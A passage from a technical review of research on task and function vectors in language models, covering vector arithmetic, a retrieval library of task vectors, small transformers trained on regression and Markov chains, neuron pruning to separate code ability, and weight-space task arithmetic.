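They used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and four tasks.

| | Copy the item | Give its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted vectors for three of the tasks from demonstrations and calculated the fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is a sum of separate parts. Write F and L for "first" and "last", C and K for "copy" and "capital", and P for everything that the prompts share, such as their layout. Then

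(L + C + P) + (F + K + P) − (F + C + P) = L + K + P

The unwanted parts cancel, leaving one copy of the layout. This fails if the parts interact. For example, if the model represents "capital of the first item" as more than "first" plus "capital", the sum will contain an unwanted extra piece.

The researchers did the same for seven other operations. Each cell below gives the accuracy with ten demonstrations, then with a function vector extracted from those demonstrations, then with the calculated sum. The scores cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

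| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32 / 15 / 60% | 86 / 73 / 37% | 81 / 91 / 94% |
| First letter, in upper case | 75 / 76 / 95% | 85 / 89 / 89% | 67 / 60 / 68% |
| Product to company | 35 / 30 / 41% | 47 / 44 / 60% | 49 / 34 / 34% |
| Capitalise the word | 91 / 64 / 76% | 94 / 63 / 70% | 99 / 93 / 95% |
| Singular to plural | 90 / 28 / 29% | 89 / 43 / 53% | 98 / 69 / 69% |
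| Present to past | 89 / 18 / 29% | 96 / 22 / 24% | 98 / 93 / 94% |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6% | 75 / 32 / 12% | 84 / 13 / 17% |
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7% | 53 / 26 / 17% | 67 / 43 / 47% |

In the best-known result, the sum scores 60% on capitals in GPT-J, nearly twice what demonstrations score. Evidently, GPT-J could do the combined task more often than it did with demonstrations. But in the 13B model the sum scores only 37%, compared with 86% for demonstrations, and in the 70B model the sum does better again. The paper doesn't explain the reversal.

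A model might also favour the last item of a list by default, in which case a vector for "capital" alone would account for much of the result. The published tables include no control for this. Hendel and colleagues' results make such a preference less likely, since LLaMA 13B repeated the first item of a bare list far more often than the last.

### Picking a word and changing it

Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because selecting a word from the context and transforming it are different parts of a language task. One vector could then trigger a mechanism that finds the word, and the other a mechanism that changes it.

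The French row doesn't fit this idea well. "Translate the last word" divides into selection and transformation as cleanly as "give the capital of the last country", yet the sum fails in all three models. GPT-J's ordinary French vector works on many single words, so an inability to translate doesn't fully explain the failure there. In Llama 2 70B, the ordinary French vector is itself weak, so a sum that includes it is unlikely to do better. Separate mechanisms may be necessary for the vector arithmetic to work, but they clearly aren't sufficient.

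Later work gives better evidence that selection has its own mechanism. Where an attention head attends depends on how well a query vector at the current token matches vectors at earlier tokens. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) took query vectors from a prompt asking a 70B Llama model to find the fruit in a list and inserted them into a prompt asking for the vehicle in a different list. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

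With heads chosen on object categories, the target became the model's top choice among the listed items in 86% of cases. With the same heads, the rate was 84% when the criterion was a person's profession, 50% for nationality and 4% for rhyme. The criterion also transferred across languages and list formats, but it transferred poorly to prompts that put the question before the list. When the question comes first, the model apparently marks the matching items as it reads them, so it has less need to search for them afterwards.

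A selection criterion can therefore be fairly portable, at least when it concerns meaning. It is less clear how far this supports the explanation of the vector sums, because the filter heads depend little on an item's position, while "first" and "last" refer only to position. The prompts also stated the criterion in words instead of demonstrating it.

### Failures of addition and failures of composition

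A low score for a sum could mean that the model can't do the combined task, that no extracted vector carries it, or that the addition went wrong. The three numbers in each cell help distinguish these cases.

GPT-J scores only 25% on last-item antonyms with demonstrations, so the summed vector's 7% is weak evidence about whether adding vectors works. On the past tense, GPT-J scores 89% with demonstrations, but only 18% with the extracted vector and 29% with the sum. Since even the extracted vector does poorly, the problem there is getting the task into a single function vector at all. Addition itself fails most clearly on the capitals task in the 13B model, where the extracted vector scores 73% and the sum 37%.

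In the 70B model, the sum matches the extracted vector or beats it by at most eight points on all eight tasks. The sum there seems to reproduce the extracted vector's behavior, including its failure on French. This is decent evidence for recombination, but every task in the table combines a position in a list with an operation on one word. None combines two operations, such as giving the French for the opposite of "clean", which is a different problem.

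*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied tasks of that second kind without adding any vectors. It measured how often a model got the combination wrong when it had got both steps right separately. Averaged over four tasks, this happened 72% of the time in the 1B version of Llama 3 and 39% in the 405B version. Models trained to reason before answering did better but still made such errors, with o4-mini failing on 18% of these examples, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When adding two vectors produces a wrong answer, the cause may therefore just be the model's ordinary difficulty with combining steps.

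They also used the logit lens to look for intermediate answers in Llama 3 3B. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always became readable in the middle layers first. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. If the model goes straight from film to year, it may have no separate "director" and "birth year" steps for two vectors to trigger, so adding the vectors could fail even on a task the model does well.

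Adding task vectors also can't specify the order of the tasks. Adding ten to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling 5 and then adding ten gives 20, but the vectors for the two operations have the same sum in either order. Something else in the model or the prompt would have to determine which operation comes first.

### Showing a model the parts

Instead of adding vectors, one can put examples of both skills in the prompt and let the model combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with 12 open models and nine combined tasks in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025). They marked each skill with an arbitrary symbol, whose meaning the model had to learn from the prompt.

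| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap only | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The query required both skills, as in "* Rich Humble #", where the answer is "Proud Poor". Prompts contained 2 to 30 examples of each simple skill and up to 10 of the combination, in random order. More combined examples raised accuracy, but more simple examples usually lowered it. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the number of examples per simple skill rose from 2 to 30.

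Given many examples of opposites, the models increasingly made the mistake of giving the opposites without the swap. They matched the query to whichever examples shared its symbols, and the combined query shares a symbol with both kinds of simple example. This would be expected if a function vector is close to a weighted vote among the demonstrations. Thirty examples of "opposites" and thirty of "swap" would not combine into "opposites, then swap", and they could outweigh a few examples of the combined task. Liu and colleagues didn't extract vectors, so this link is only a guess.

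Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably help. One model wrote two steps but didn't match each skill to its step. It correctly turned "* Grow Respect #" into "Shrink Disrespect #", but then applied both operations instead of only swapping the words, and ended with "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps and put the simple examples into the same format, with question marks for the missing parts. The swap example became "Step1: ???, Step2: Sad Less #, Step3: Less Sad". With 30 examples of each simple skill and two of the combination, average accuracy across the 12 models was about 64% with plain examples, 67% with intermediate results and 73% with aligned steps. Aligned steps gave higher accuracy than plain examples in every model except Llama 2 7B.

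The simple examples evidently contained usable information, but most of the models couldn't tell where to apply it. With aligned steps, though, the researchers do part of the composing by showing which skill each step needs, and the model writes down the first result before starting on the second. It never has to hold both tasks in one internal state, as it would with a vector sum. Liu and colleagues note that they didn't test the most capable models.

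### A library of task vectors

A collection of task vectors could be useful even if the vectors can't be added together. *ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) built a library for 20 tasks, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, language understanding, and questions about bias and ethics. For each task, they ran the model on ten prompts with 16 demonstrations each and saved the last token's state at every layer. They used separate queries to find the layer where inserting the state worked best, and stored that layer's number with the vector.

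When a new query arrives, the system has to find the right vector without knowing the task:

1. A small language model, separate from the main one, scores how likely it is that the query and each stored prompt belong to the same task.
2. If the best score is below a threshold, the main model answers without help.
3. Otherwise, the system retrieves the ten best matches, which vote on the layer to use.
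4. The system adds the task vector to the last token's state at twice its normal strength.

The researchers trained the scoring model on pairs of queries and prompts labelled as belonging to the same task or to different ones. They also tried to find the right entry by comparing the query's embedding with the stored vectors. This worked very badly, even though the vectors can make the language model do a task once they have been chosen. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect search, was 0.96 for the trained model and at most 0.28 for direct comparison.

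The table gives average scores over the 20 tasks.

| Model | No demonstrations | With the library | 16 demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 43.7% | 53.0% | 63% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 21.7% | 34.5% | 31.3% | 133% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.6% | 32.7% | 24.7% | n/a |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.4 points, though these scores give about 12. The two larger models recover a bit more than half of the gain that demonstrations provide, with prompts about a twentieth as long. Pythia has no recovery figure because demonstrations hardly help it. The queries were worded differently from the stored prompts, so the vectors worked across templates. However, combining the library with demonstrations retrieved by keyword search lowered Llama's average from 55.8% to 53.1% and also lowered Mistral's, apparently because a stored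 vector can interfere with a task that the prompt already shows.

### The mathematics-only library

To test whether the system helps only in the subjects its library covers, the researchers gave Mistral a library containing just mathematics vectors. Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%, while its scores in the other subjects stayed about the same.

The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the vector may have done little more than get Mistral to answer in the expected form. The questions are multiple choice, with five options in one dataset and up to ten in the other, so guessing would score roughly 15%. A model that scores 2.6% is mostly failing to give a letter at all. Even with 16 demonstrations, Mistral scored only about 24%.

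Other results in the paper suggest that answer format matters throughout. Llama averaged 10% on the 20 tasks without an instruction before the question and 31% with one. Adding vectors raised these averages to 41% and 44%, so the vectors largely made up for the missing instruction. The instructions mostly described the kind of question and how to answer it.

Scores on the other subjects stayed the same because the system retrieved almost no vectors for them, compared with an average of 9.8 out of a possible ten for mathematics questions. *ELICIT* reports that forcing the best-matching vector onto every query lowered scores from 58.8% to 47.8% on knowledge and from 28.8% to 15.7% on language understanding. The isolation between subjects therefore comes from the retrieval step rather than the vectors themselves.

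The same forced vectors raised the score on bias and ethics questions from 42.2% to 53.1%. The paper describes this test alongside the mathematics-only library. If the test used that library, the rise is very unlikely to reflect mathematical skill, and answer format is again the obvious explanation.

### A library outside the model

Wang and colleagues present their results as a step towards operating a model's capabilities as modules. This is reasonable as engineering, because a saved state can be reused in place of demonstrations, including on differently worded questions. The results are much weaker evidence about how the model stores tasks, because the researchers chose the tasks, made one set of entries for each and trained another network to find them. A model whose representations of tasks and inputs were thoroughly entangled could still support such a library, as long as some of its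 saved states pushed it towards the right kind of answer.

The model also creates these states again each time it reads demonstrations. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it keeps a list of them or looks one up when a query arrives. Kharlapenko and colleagues' antonym feature is better evidence for something like an entry in an internal list.

The library doesn't test recombination either, because retrieval is meant to find vectors for one task. In the paper's worked example, a chemistry question about balancing an equation, all ten retrieved vectors came from the same set of mathematics problems. A harder test would use queries that need two stored tasks at once and compare the results of using both vectors with those of using either one alone.

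## Small models in which the task is known exactly

No one can fully specify the antonym task or list every task in a language model's training data, so it is hard to say what an antonym vector should contain or which tasks are new to the model. Some researchers avoid both problems by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. They know the rule behind every prompt and can often calculate the best possible answer.

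### Reading a weight from examples

Much of this work uses linear regression, in a setup that goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt has its own random weight vector w, which is the task, and pairs inputs x with answers w·x. The linear task of Yang, Lin and colleagues has the same form, but its vectors have six numbers instead of 20.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out what a very simple transformer learns from such prompts. It has a single attention layer without softmax, like the model behind the rank-one limit on task vectors. Its inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The researchers proved that, from a suitable starting point, training leads to the prediction

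ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M)(y₁x₁ + … + y_Mx_M)

where x is the query and M is the number of examples in the prompt. The matrix Γ depends only on the training data:

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (1/N) tr(Λ) I

Here N is the number of examples in each training prompt, tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances, and I is the identity matrix. When N is large, Γ is close to Λ.

Everything after xᵀ in the prediction is an estimate of w that doesn't depend on the query. The model therefore satisfies Hendel and colleagues' equation exactly, where A estimates w from the demonstrations and f multiplies the estimate by the query. But the network never stores this estimate, so it has no task state to patch even though the function it computes is separable. Like Dong and colleagues' linear model, it gets the same prediction by comparing the query with each example and adding up the weighted answers.

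A case with a single number as input shows what happens when the input distribution changes. Suppose w = 3, the training inputs had variance 1, and every prompt has many examples. Γ is then about 1, so the model estimates w as the average of y·x, which is 3 times the average of x².

| Variance of the examples | Average of y·x | Model's estimate of w | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 3 | 3 | 3 / 1 = 3 |
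| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 / 4 = 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 |

When the example inputs have variance 1, the model outputs 6 for a query of 2 and 300 for a query of 100. Both are correct, even though 100 is far outside the training range. When the example inputs have variance 4, the model outputs 24 for a query of 2 instead of 6. Least squares, the standard method, avoids this error by dividing by the variance of the inputs in the prompt. The trained model divides by the variance of its training inputs, which is fixed in its weights.

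So the model applies the task correctly to new queries but infers it incorrectly from new kinds of examples. A transfer experiment that varies only the query would not detect this failure. Nadaf found that wording matters mainly in the template a vector comes from. This may be a similar case, although the cause could be quite different.

The estimate can also be wrong when the distribution doesn't change. With 20 coordinates of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, Γ is 1.525 times the identity matrix, so the model recovers w at only about two thirds of its true size, however many examples the test prompt contains.

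### Varied training and larger models

Zhang and colleagues proved that varying the variance from prompt to prompt during training doesn't correct their model's error, because a single linear layer can still apply only one fixed correction. If the training variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and prompts are long, the estimate tends to λw/3, where λ is the variance of the examples in the prompt. With w = 3, the estimate is now 1 for examples of variance 1 and 4 for examples of variance 4, and it is right only when the variance is 3. Prompts with large variances produce the largest errors, so training favours a correction that suits them.

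The researchers also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same kind of regression task, with 20 coordinates. A model trained on only one covariance matrix handled varied ones of about the same average size, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Models trained on varied covariances did better at high variances, but still fell short of least squares when the multiplier was 9. Depth and nonlinearity therefore help a model partly handle changes in covariance, and varied training helps a bit more.

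Error also spiked in all of these models when the test prompt had more examples than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the position codes are the cause, because training never updates the codes for positions beyond the end of the training prompts. If so, this failure has little to do with how the models represent w.

### Looking for the task state

Yang, Lin and colleagues looked for a state that would carry w from one prompt to another. They trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with up to 63 demonstrations, then saved its state at the last answer and inserted it at a placeholder token before a query with no demonstrations. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without information about the task.

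This result suggests that the vector contains a mapping, but a vector that only identified a pattern would also reduce the error, because Yang and colleagues drew each w from around one of six patterns in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The paper gives the spread around each pattern as a covariance of 1/4. An uninformed guess would then have an error of 2.3, which doesn't match the published errors, so those errors may be halved, or 1/4 may be the standard deviation. Identifying the pattern would leave an error of 0.75 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. The error with the vector is 0.25, which is lower than both, so the vector probably carries some information about the exact weights too.

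The vector appeared only when each answer directly followed its input. There was no evidence of a task vector when an extra token separated them, like the arrow in "hot → cold". The three-layer model held the task mostly at its second layer, while deeper models tended to spread it over several layers. In some models with four to six layers, the vector was clearest after about four demonstrations and weakened as more were added. In an eight-layer model, inserting the vector gave results hardly better than guessing.

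Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can approximate least squares from scratch for each query, so it relies less on a summary from earlier in the prompt. The eight-layer model still learned from demonstrations, so successful in-context learning doesn't guarantee a state that can be moved.

### Training a model to form the vector

To get a stronger vector, the researchers made its performance part of the training objective:

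loss = error with demonstrations + error on a bare query with the state inserted

After each demonstration, the training procedure takes the state at a chosen layer, inserts it into a prompt with a new query and no examples, and measures the error. Training reduces this error along with the usual error on the prompt with demonstrations. The earlier layers therefore have to put the task into a single state that the later layers can use.

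In eight-layer models, this training made the inserted vector work nearly as well as a full set of demonstrations, provided the chosen layer wasn't one of the first. Ordinary in-context performance stayed about the same. The effect held for linear regression, for a version that takes the sine of w·x, and for the rule (a·x + b) mod 1000.

Models trained this way were also sometimes more robust. They adapted much better than ordinary models when the rule in a (a·x + b) mod 1000 prompt changed at the sixth position. The improvement was slight on a regression task with squared inputs. The extra loss also helped models predict symbols in sequences generated by small automata when 4 of the 32 examples had random labels.

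These tests changed the rule or corrupted the demonstrations, so they don't show whether the vector would work on a new kind of input. A more direct test would combine this training with Zhang and colleagues' change of variance. If a vector from examples of variance 1 worked on queries of variance 4, but a vector from examples of variance 4 failed on all queries, the failure would again be in the reading step.

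Training with the extra loss shows that a transformer can learn to separate task from input with little downside. This is weaker evidence about language models, because ordinary next-word training doesn't reward a state for working in another prompt.

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the same division as an encoder and a decoder. In that account, separable task representations and task-specific decoding emerge together during training. This is plausible because a state that distinguishes tasks doesn't improve predictions until later layers use it, and those layers can't learn to use it while the states for different tasks look alike. But "separable" here means that the model's states for different tasks are easy to tell apart, and Li and colleagues' decoders showed that this isn't enough for a module.

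### Moving a Markov chain between sequences

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used chains with ten states, each defined by a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. They drew K tables at random and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those chains. The chain is the task, the sequence so far serves as the demonstrations, and the current state is the query.

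With a small K, the model learns to recognise which of the known chains produced the sequence. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second feed-forward layer combines the average φ with the current state s_n to predict the next one:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

π̂_n = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

where π̂_n is the list of predicted probabilities. This is very close to f(x; A(S)). The one impurity is that the average includes the pair that ends in the current state, but its weight is only 1/n.

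To test this account, the researchers ran the model on one sequence, A, and saved the value of φ at every position. They then inserted these values while the model read another sequence, B. Suppose state 3 usually leads to state 7 in A's chain and to state 2 in B's. If the patched model predicts 7 when B has reached state 3, the model is applying A's rule to B's current state.

Because every table was known, the test could compare full sets of probabilities instead of only checking whether the top answer was right. The patched model's predictions were similar to those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from A and took the current state from B. This comparison also distinguishes a transferred task from a transferred answer, since an answer carried over from A would fit A's current state instead of B's. One sentence in the appendix seems to swap the labels of two predictors, but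 the main text is clear.

Moving φ transferred only the identity of a known chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders on φ and found that, for a small enough K, it encoded which chain was likely but not the transition statistics of the sequence. Identifying one of 128 chains takes seven bits, whereas a ten-by-ten transition table has 90 independent probabilities. The model's weights store those probabilities, so φ only selects among stored tasks.

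### Counting instead of recognising

When K is larger, the model first learns an induction head, which here averages whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If the current state is 3, and 3 has led to 7 twice and to 4 once, the model gives 7 a probability of about two thirds. This works even for chains the model was not trained on.

The induction head starts its search from the current state, so the traced circuit has no step that summarises the whole chain before the query. The patching results cover only models that recognise known chains, and it isn't obvious what to patch in the others. In this setting, the method that handles new tasks seems less modular than the one that recognises known chains.

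The model began with recognition when there were fewer than about 94 chains. With more chains, it learned to count first. It then switched to recognition if trained long enough, but only up to an estimated 7,000 chains. Between those two numbers, longer training should therefore make the task easier to move but make the model worse at new tasks.

The lower threshold seems to depend on which method develops first. Cutting the counting circuit's learning rate to a tenth roughly doubled the threshold, with the same architecture and data. A model may therefore use recognition because it develops faster in training, rather than because it suits the task better.

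A pooled vector can also carry a new chain, but under narrower conditions. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with no induction head, which could only encode pairs, average them and decode the result. The model predicted unseen chains about as well as the ideal counting method if it was trained on very many chains and φ had about 100 numbers or more, enough for every entry in the table. With few training chains, the model used φ to tell those chains apart, even when φ had room for the whole table.

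The full transformer behaved similarly when the researchers blocked its induction head by making the second attention layer attend equally to every position. So the architecture allows vectors that contain a task, but ordinary training led to an easier solution.

### More training tasks

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, had earlier found a similar change in modular arithmetic. Their tasks have the form

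z = (ax + by) mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. If a = 2 and b = 3, the input (5, 10) gives 40, which leaves 11. The model sees up to 32 worked examples and has to work out the rule from them. The paper calls the pair (a, b) a task vector, but it is the rule's two coefficients, not an activation.

When training included at least 256 of the 841 tasks, a six-layer transformer could solve tasks left out of training. Its accuracy on the training tasks declined at the same time, which suggests that it had moved from selecting a rule learned in training to inferring the rule from the examples.

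With 256 training tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded during training. He et al. attribute this to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, with the memorising circuits eventually dominating. A four-layer model trained on the same number of tasks kept some of the ability to the end of training, while a two-layer model failed on new tasks. Extra depth made the problem easier to learn but also left more room for memorising.

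The number of tasks wasn't enough by itself. The training tasks came in structured sets of four, and each task had an equal share of every batch. With randomly composed batches, the models couldn't learn any tasks. The threshold of 256 therefore applies to training sets arranged this way.

These results show when a model can do a new task, not whether a vector can move that task to another prompt. The Markov chain results might suggest that a model that works out new rules has less of a separate task state. But a model could naturally solve the arithmetic by finding a and b first, and such a model could well have a task state worth moving.

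### Which conditions apply to language models

In these small models, a movable task state is most likely when training makes a summary of the task useful and the model has no easier way to find the answer. Training on a limited set of recurring tasks encourages summaries that only identify which known task is being used. For a vector to represent a new task, the model must train on many different tasks and the vector must have enough capacity. Blocking direct comparison between the query and the examples, or adding a loss that rewards transfer, may also help.

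The conditions under which small models form task vectors don't carry over well to language models. Yang and colleagues' vector had almost disappeared in models with eight layers, yet Hendel and colleagues patched tasks successfully in models with 28 to 60. The small models formed no vector when a separate token came between input and answer, but Hendel and colleagues found theirs at the arrow, which is such a token. Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model uses the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarise the task, and that the arrow provides no such cue to a model trained only on numbers.

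We can't compare a language model with thresholds such as 94 chains or 256 arithmetic tasks, because those figures depend on the size of the model, the length of training and how the researchers chose the tasks. Ordinary text also isn't divided into tasks, and a skill such as giving antonyms may share parts with many others.

The variance result has no exact counterpart in word tasks either, but an experiment could test whether a language model fails at inferring a task from examples or at applying it to queries. A researcher could extract one antonym vector from everyday word pairs and another from rare medical ones, then try both on everyday and medical queries. If the medical vector failed on both kinds of query while the everyday vector worked on both, the model would be failing to infer the task from unfamiliar examples. If both vectors failed only on medical queries, the model would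 be failing to apply the task to those queries.

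## Separating and recombining abilities in the weights

In-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged, and none of the vector experiments located the weights that turn "clean" into "dirty". Other researchers have looked for separate abilities in the weights, either by removing part of a model and checking what it can no longer do or by combining the weights of copies trained on different things.

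The abilities in these experiments, such as writing code or solving maths problems, come from training, so the results are only indirect evidence about in-context tasks. A model could have a distinct signal for each task and still run every task through the same weights, or it could store its abilities separately and have no signal that anyone can move between prompts.

### Removing the ability to write code

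*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a post about Meta's OPT models, proposed a demanding test. If researchers removed everything except the part that writes code, the model should answer a passage of Shakespeare with code. The post found no strong evidence for or against modules in OPT's activations. It also acknowledged that altering the output layer could make a model pass this test without isolating anything.

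Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried the reverse, removing code and keeping the rest. They worked with OPT, Galactica (another Meta model) and two other families. For each neuron, a single unit inside a layer, they measured the average size of its activation on code and on general text, and computed

score = activation on code / (activation on general text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They set the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores to zero, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times. Recalculating matters because other parts of a model sometimes take over from the ones removed.

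Plotting accuracy on code against accuracy on general text after each pruning step gives a pruning curve. If pruning reduces both equally, the curve is a diagonal line. If the two abilities depend on different neurons, accuracy on code falls to zero before accuracy on general text changes. The largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell between these two cases. When its accuracy on code had dropped by 35%, its accuracy on general text had dropped by about 5%. When the drop on code reached 80%, the drop on general text was about 20%.

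The area under the curve can turn all this into one number. Put general text on the horizontal axis and code on the vertical, both as shares of their original accuracy, and scale the area so that the diagonal has an area of 1. Then

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

which is 0% for the diagonal and 100% for perfect separation. In preliminary runs on OPT and Galactica, the larger models scored about 65–75% for code against general text, and the smaller ones about 45–65%. Python was much harder to separate from other code, at 20–35% in the larger models and 0–20% in the smaller ones. The general text in those runs still contained some code, which probably lowered the first set of scores.

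A separability score of 70% suggests more modularity than the model has. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its original accuracy on general text when its accuracy on code has fallen to 40% of the original, and 60% when its accuracy on code reaches zero. The scaled area is 0.26, so the separability is 74%, even though removing code completely also removes 40% of the accuracy on general text. The score also weights badly damaged models as heavily as nearly intact ones, and only the nearly intact ones would be useful.

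The accuracies measure next-token prediction, which is only a proxy for ability. Many tokens in a program are brackets and indentation, which a model could predict well without being able to write code that runs.

In three of the four models that Pochinkov and Schoots compared, removing feed-forward neurons separated code from general text better than removing attention neurons. In OPT 1.3B, removing feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 60 points between the accuracy drops on code and general text, compared with 28 points for attention neurons. Pythia 1.4B showed no difference between the two types of neuron. This pattern would fit with attention heads carrying the task signal and feed-forward layers holding more of the specialised knowledge, but Pochinkov and Schoots caution that the result could depend on the task.

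### A task or a kind of text

Code differs from prose in vocabulary and layout as well as in what the model has to do. Because the method picks neurons that are active on code, it may remove the ones that recognise brackets and leave intact whatever the model uses to work out an algorithm. Asking the pruned model to explain an algorithm in plain English would help show whether it has lost the ability to work out algorithms or only the ability to recognise code syntax. Without such a test, the pruning curves may show only that code and prose use partly different neurons, not that a task is separate from the text it applies to.

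Later experiments on Mistral 7B provide some evidence that pruning affects more than how a model handles the surface style of a text. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, pruned the model until its accuracy on one collection of text had fallen by about 20%, then tested it on other collections and on multiple-choice exam questions. After pruning that targeted biomedical papers, accuracy on professional medicine questions fell to 65% of its original value, while accuracy on code stayed at 96%. Exam questions don't look much like research papers, so the pruning presumably damaged medical knowledge.

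Other effects were harder to explain. Pruning for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while pruning for the proceedings reduced it only to 78%. Both collections may contain text in several languages, in which case the pruning may have removed neurons used for languages other than English. Pruning for code seemed to raise accuracy on abstract algebra questions to 118%, but the published percentages fit an original score of 28 correct answers, so the model probably answered only five more questions correctly.

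Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in a copy of Mistral with random weights. The overlaps between the neurons selected for different collections of text correlated with those in the trained model. A random network has no learned abilities, so its overlaps must come from similarities between the texts. Part of the apparent specialisation in the trained model would therefore exist without training. Training did change the pattern, and related collections, such as the two sets of biomedical papers, kept their overlaps or gained larger ones.

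*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes an alternative to pruning, partly because pruning's effect on a model's overall abilities is unknown. The method leaves the neurons in place and adjusts those whose activations differ most between the skill to forget and the skills to keep. This might do less damage, but it also selects neurons by their activations, so it would have the same difficulty distinguishing a skill from the text that goes with it.

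### From one review site to another

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

They call τ a task vector. It is a weight difference with one entry for every weight in the model, whereas Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are saved activations. Adding λτ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model when λ is 1 and moves the model away from the task when λ is negative.

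Subtracting an ability from the weights is another way to test whether it is isolated. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size had no effect on toxicity. Subtraction worked more cleanly than most of the pruning results, although they checked for side effects only on Wikipedia text.

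Their analogies address the question of task and domain more directly. The aim was to classify reviews on Yelp as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews for training. They started with a model fine-tuned on labelled Amazon reviews and corrected for the change of site:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The two differences in brackets come from models trained only to predict text from each site, which needs no labels. If each weight difference is a sum of separate parts, with S for sentiment, A and Y for the two sites, and P for predicting text, then

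(S + A) + (Y + P) − (A + P) = S + Y

The table shows results for three sizes of Google's text model T5. In the recovery ratio, the baseline is the model fine-tuned on the other site, and the ceiling is the model fine-tuned on the target site.

| Target site and model | Fine-tuned on the other site | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target site | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% | 52% |
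| Yelp, base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 64% |
| Yelp, large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 20% |
| Amazon, small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 48% |
| Amazon, base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 79% |
| Amazon, large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 57% |

The analogy comes within 0.3 to 1.2 points of direct fine-tuning, but most of the transfer happens without any arithmetic on the weights. A model trained on Amazon labels already sorts Yelp reviews nearly as well as one trained on Yelp labels, and correcting for the site adds between 0.1 and 1.9 points.

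Even these small gains may not all come from knowledge of the target site. The researchers tried 11 strengths for the sentiment difference and 11 for the text differences, and kept the best of the 121 combinations. One combination is the plain model from the other site, so the analogy couldn't do worse than this baseline on the tuning data. A useful control would replace the Yelp text with text from a third site. If the gains were just as large, they would have little to do with Yelp.

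Ilharco and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on images, estimating how to recognise sketches of lions from sketches of dogs and photographs of both animals. Across the three models and four groups of images, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points, nearly all of it from the sketches, which gained 6.3 points while the photographs gained 0.5. These gains are measured against the original model, though. Adding only the weight difference for other sketches might have given much of the same gain, because it would have taught the model about drawings in general.

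In another example, "king" was estimated from "queen", "man" and "woman", and the largest model then recognised every picture of a king. However, each new category had the same label, "something", and the alternatives were the thousand ordinary categories of a standard image test. A model that had only learned to call pictures of people "something" could therefore score very well without distinguishing kings from queens.

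### Separate parts for language and task

The weight differences above cover the whole model. In 2020, *MAD-X* (2020) gave language and task their own weights from the start, using adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer of a model whose own weights stay frozen. An adapter squeezes the state h into fewer numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ, expands the result again and adds it to the running state r:

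output = r + U σ(D h)

where D and U are the two matrices that training adjusts. Suppose the task is to find names of people and places in Swahili text, but all the labelled examples are English. The procedure is:

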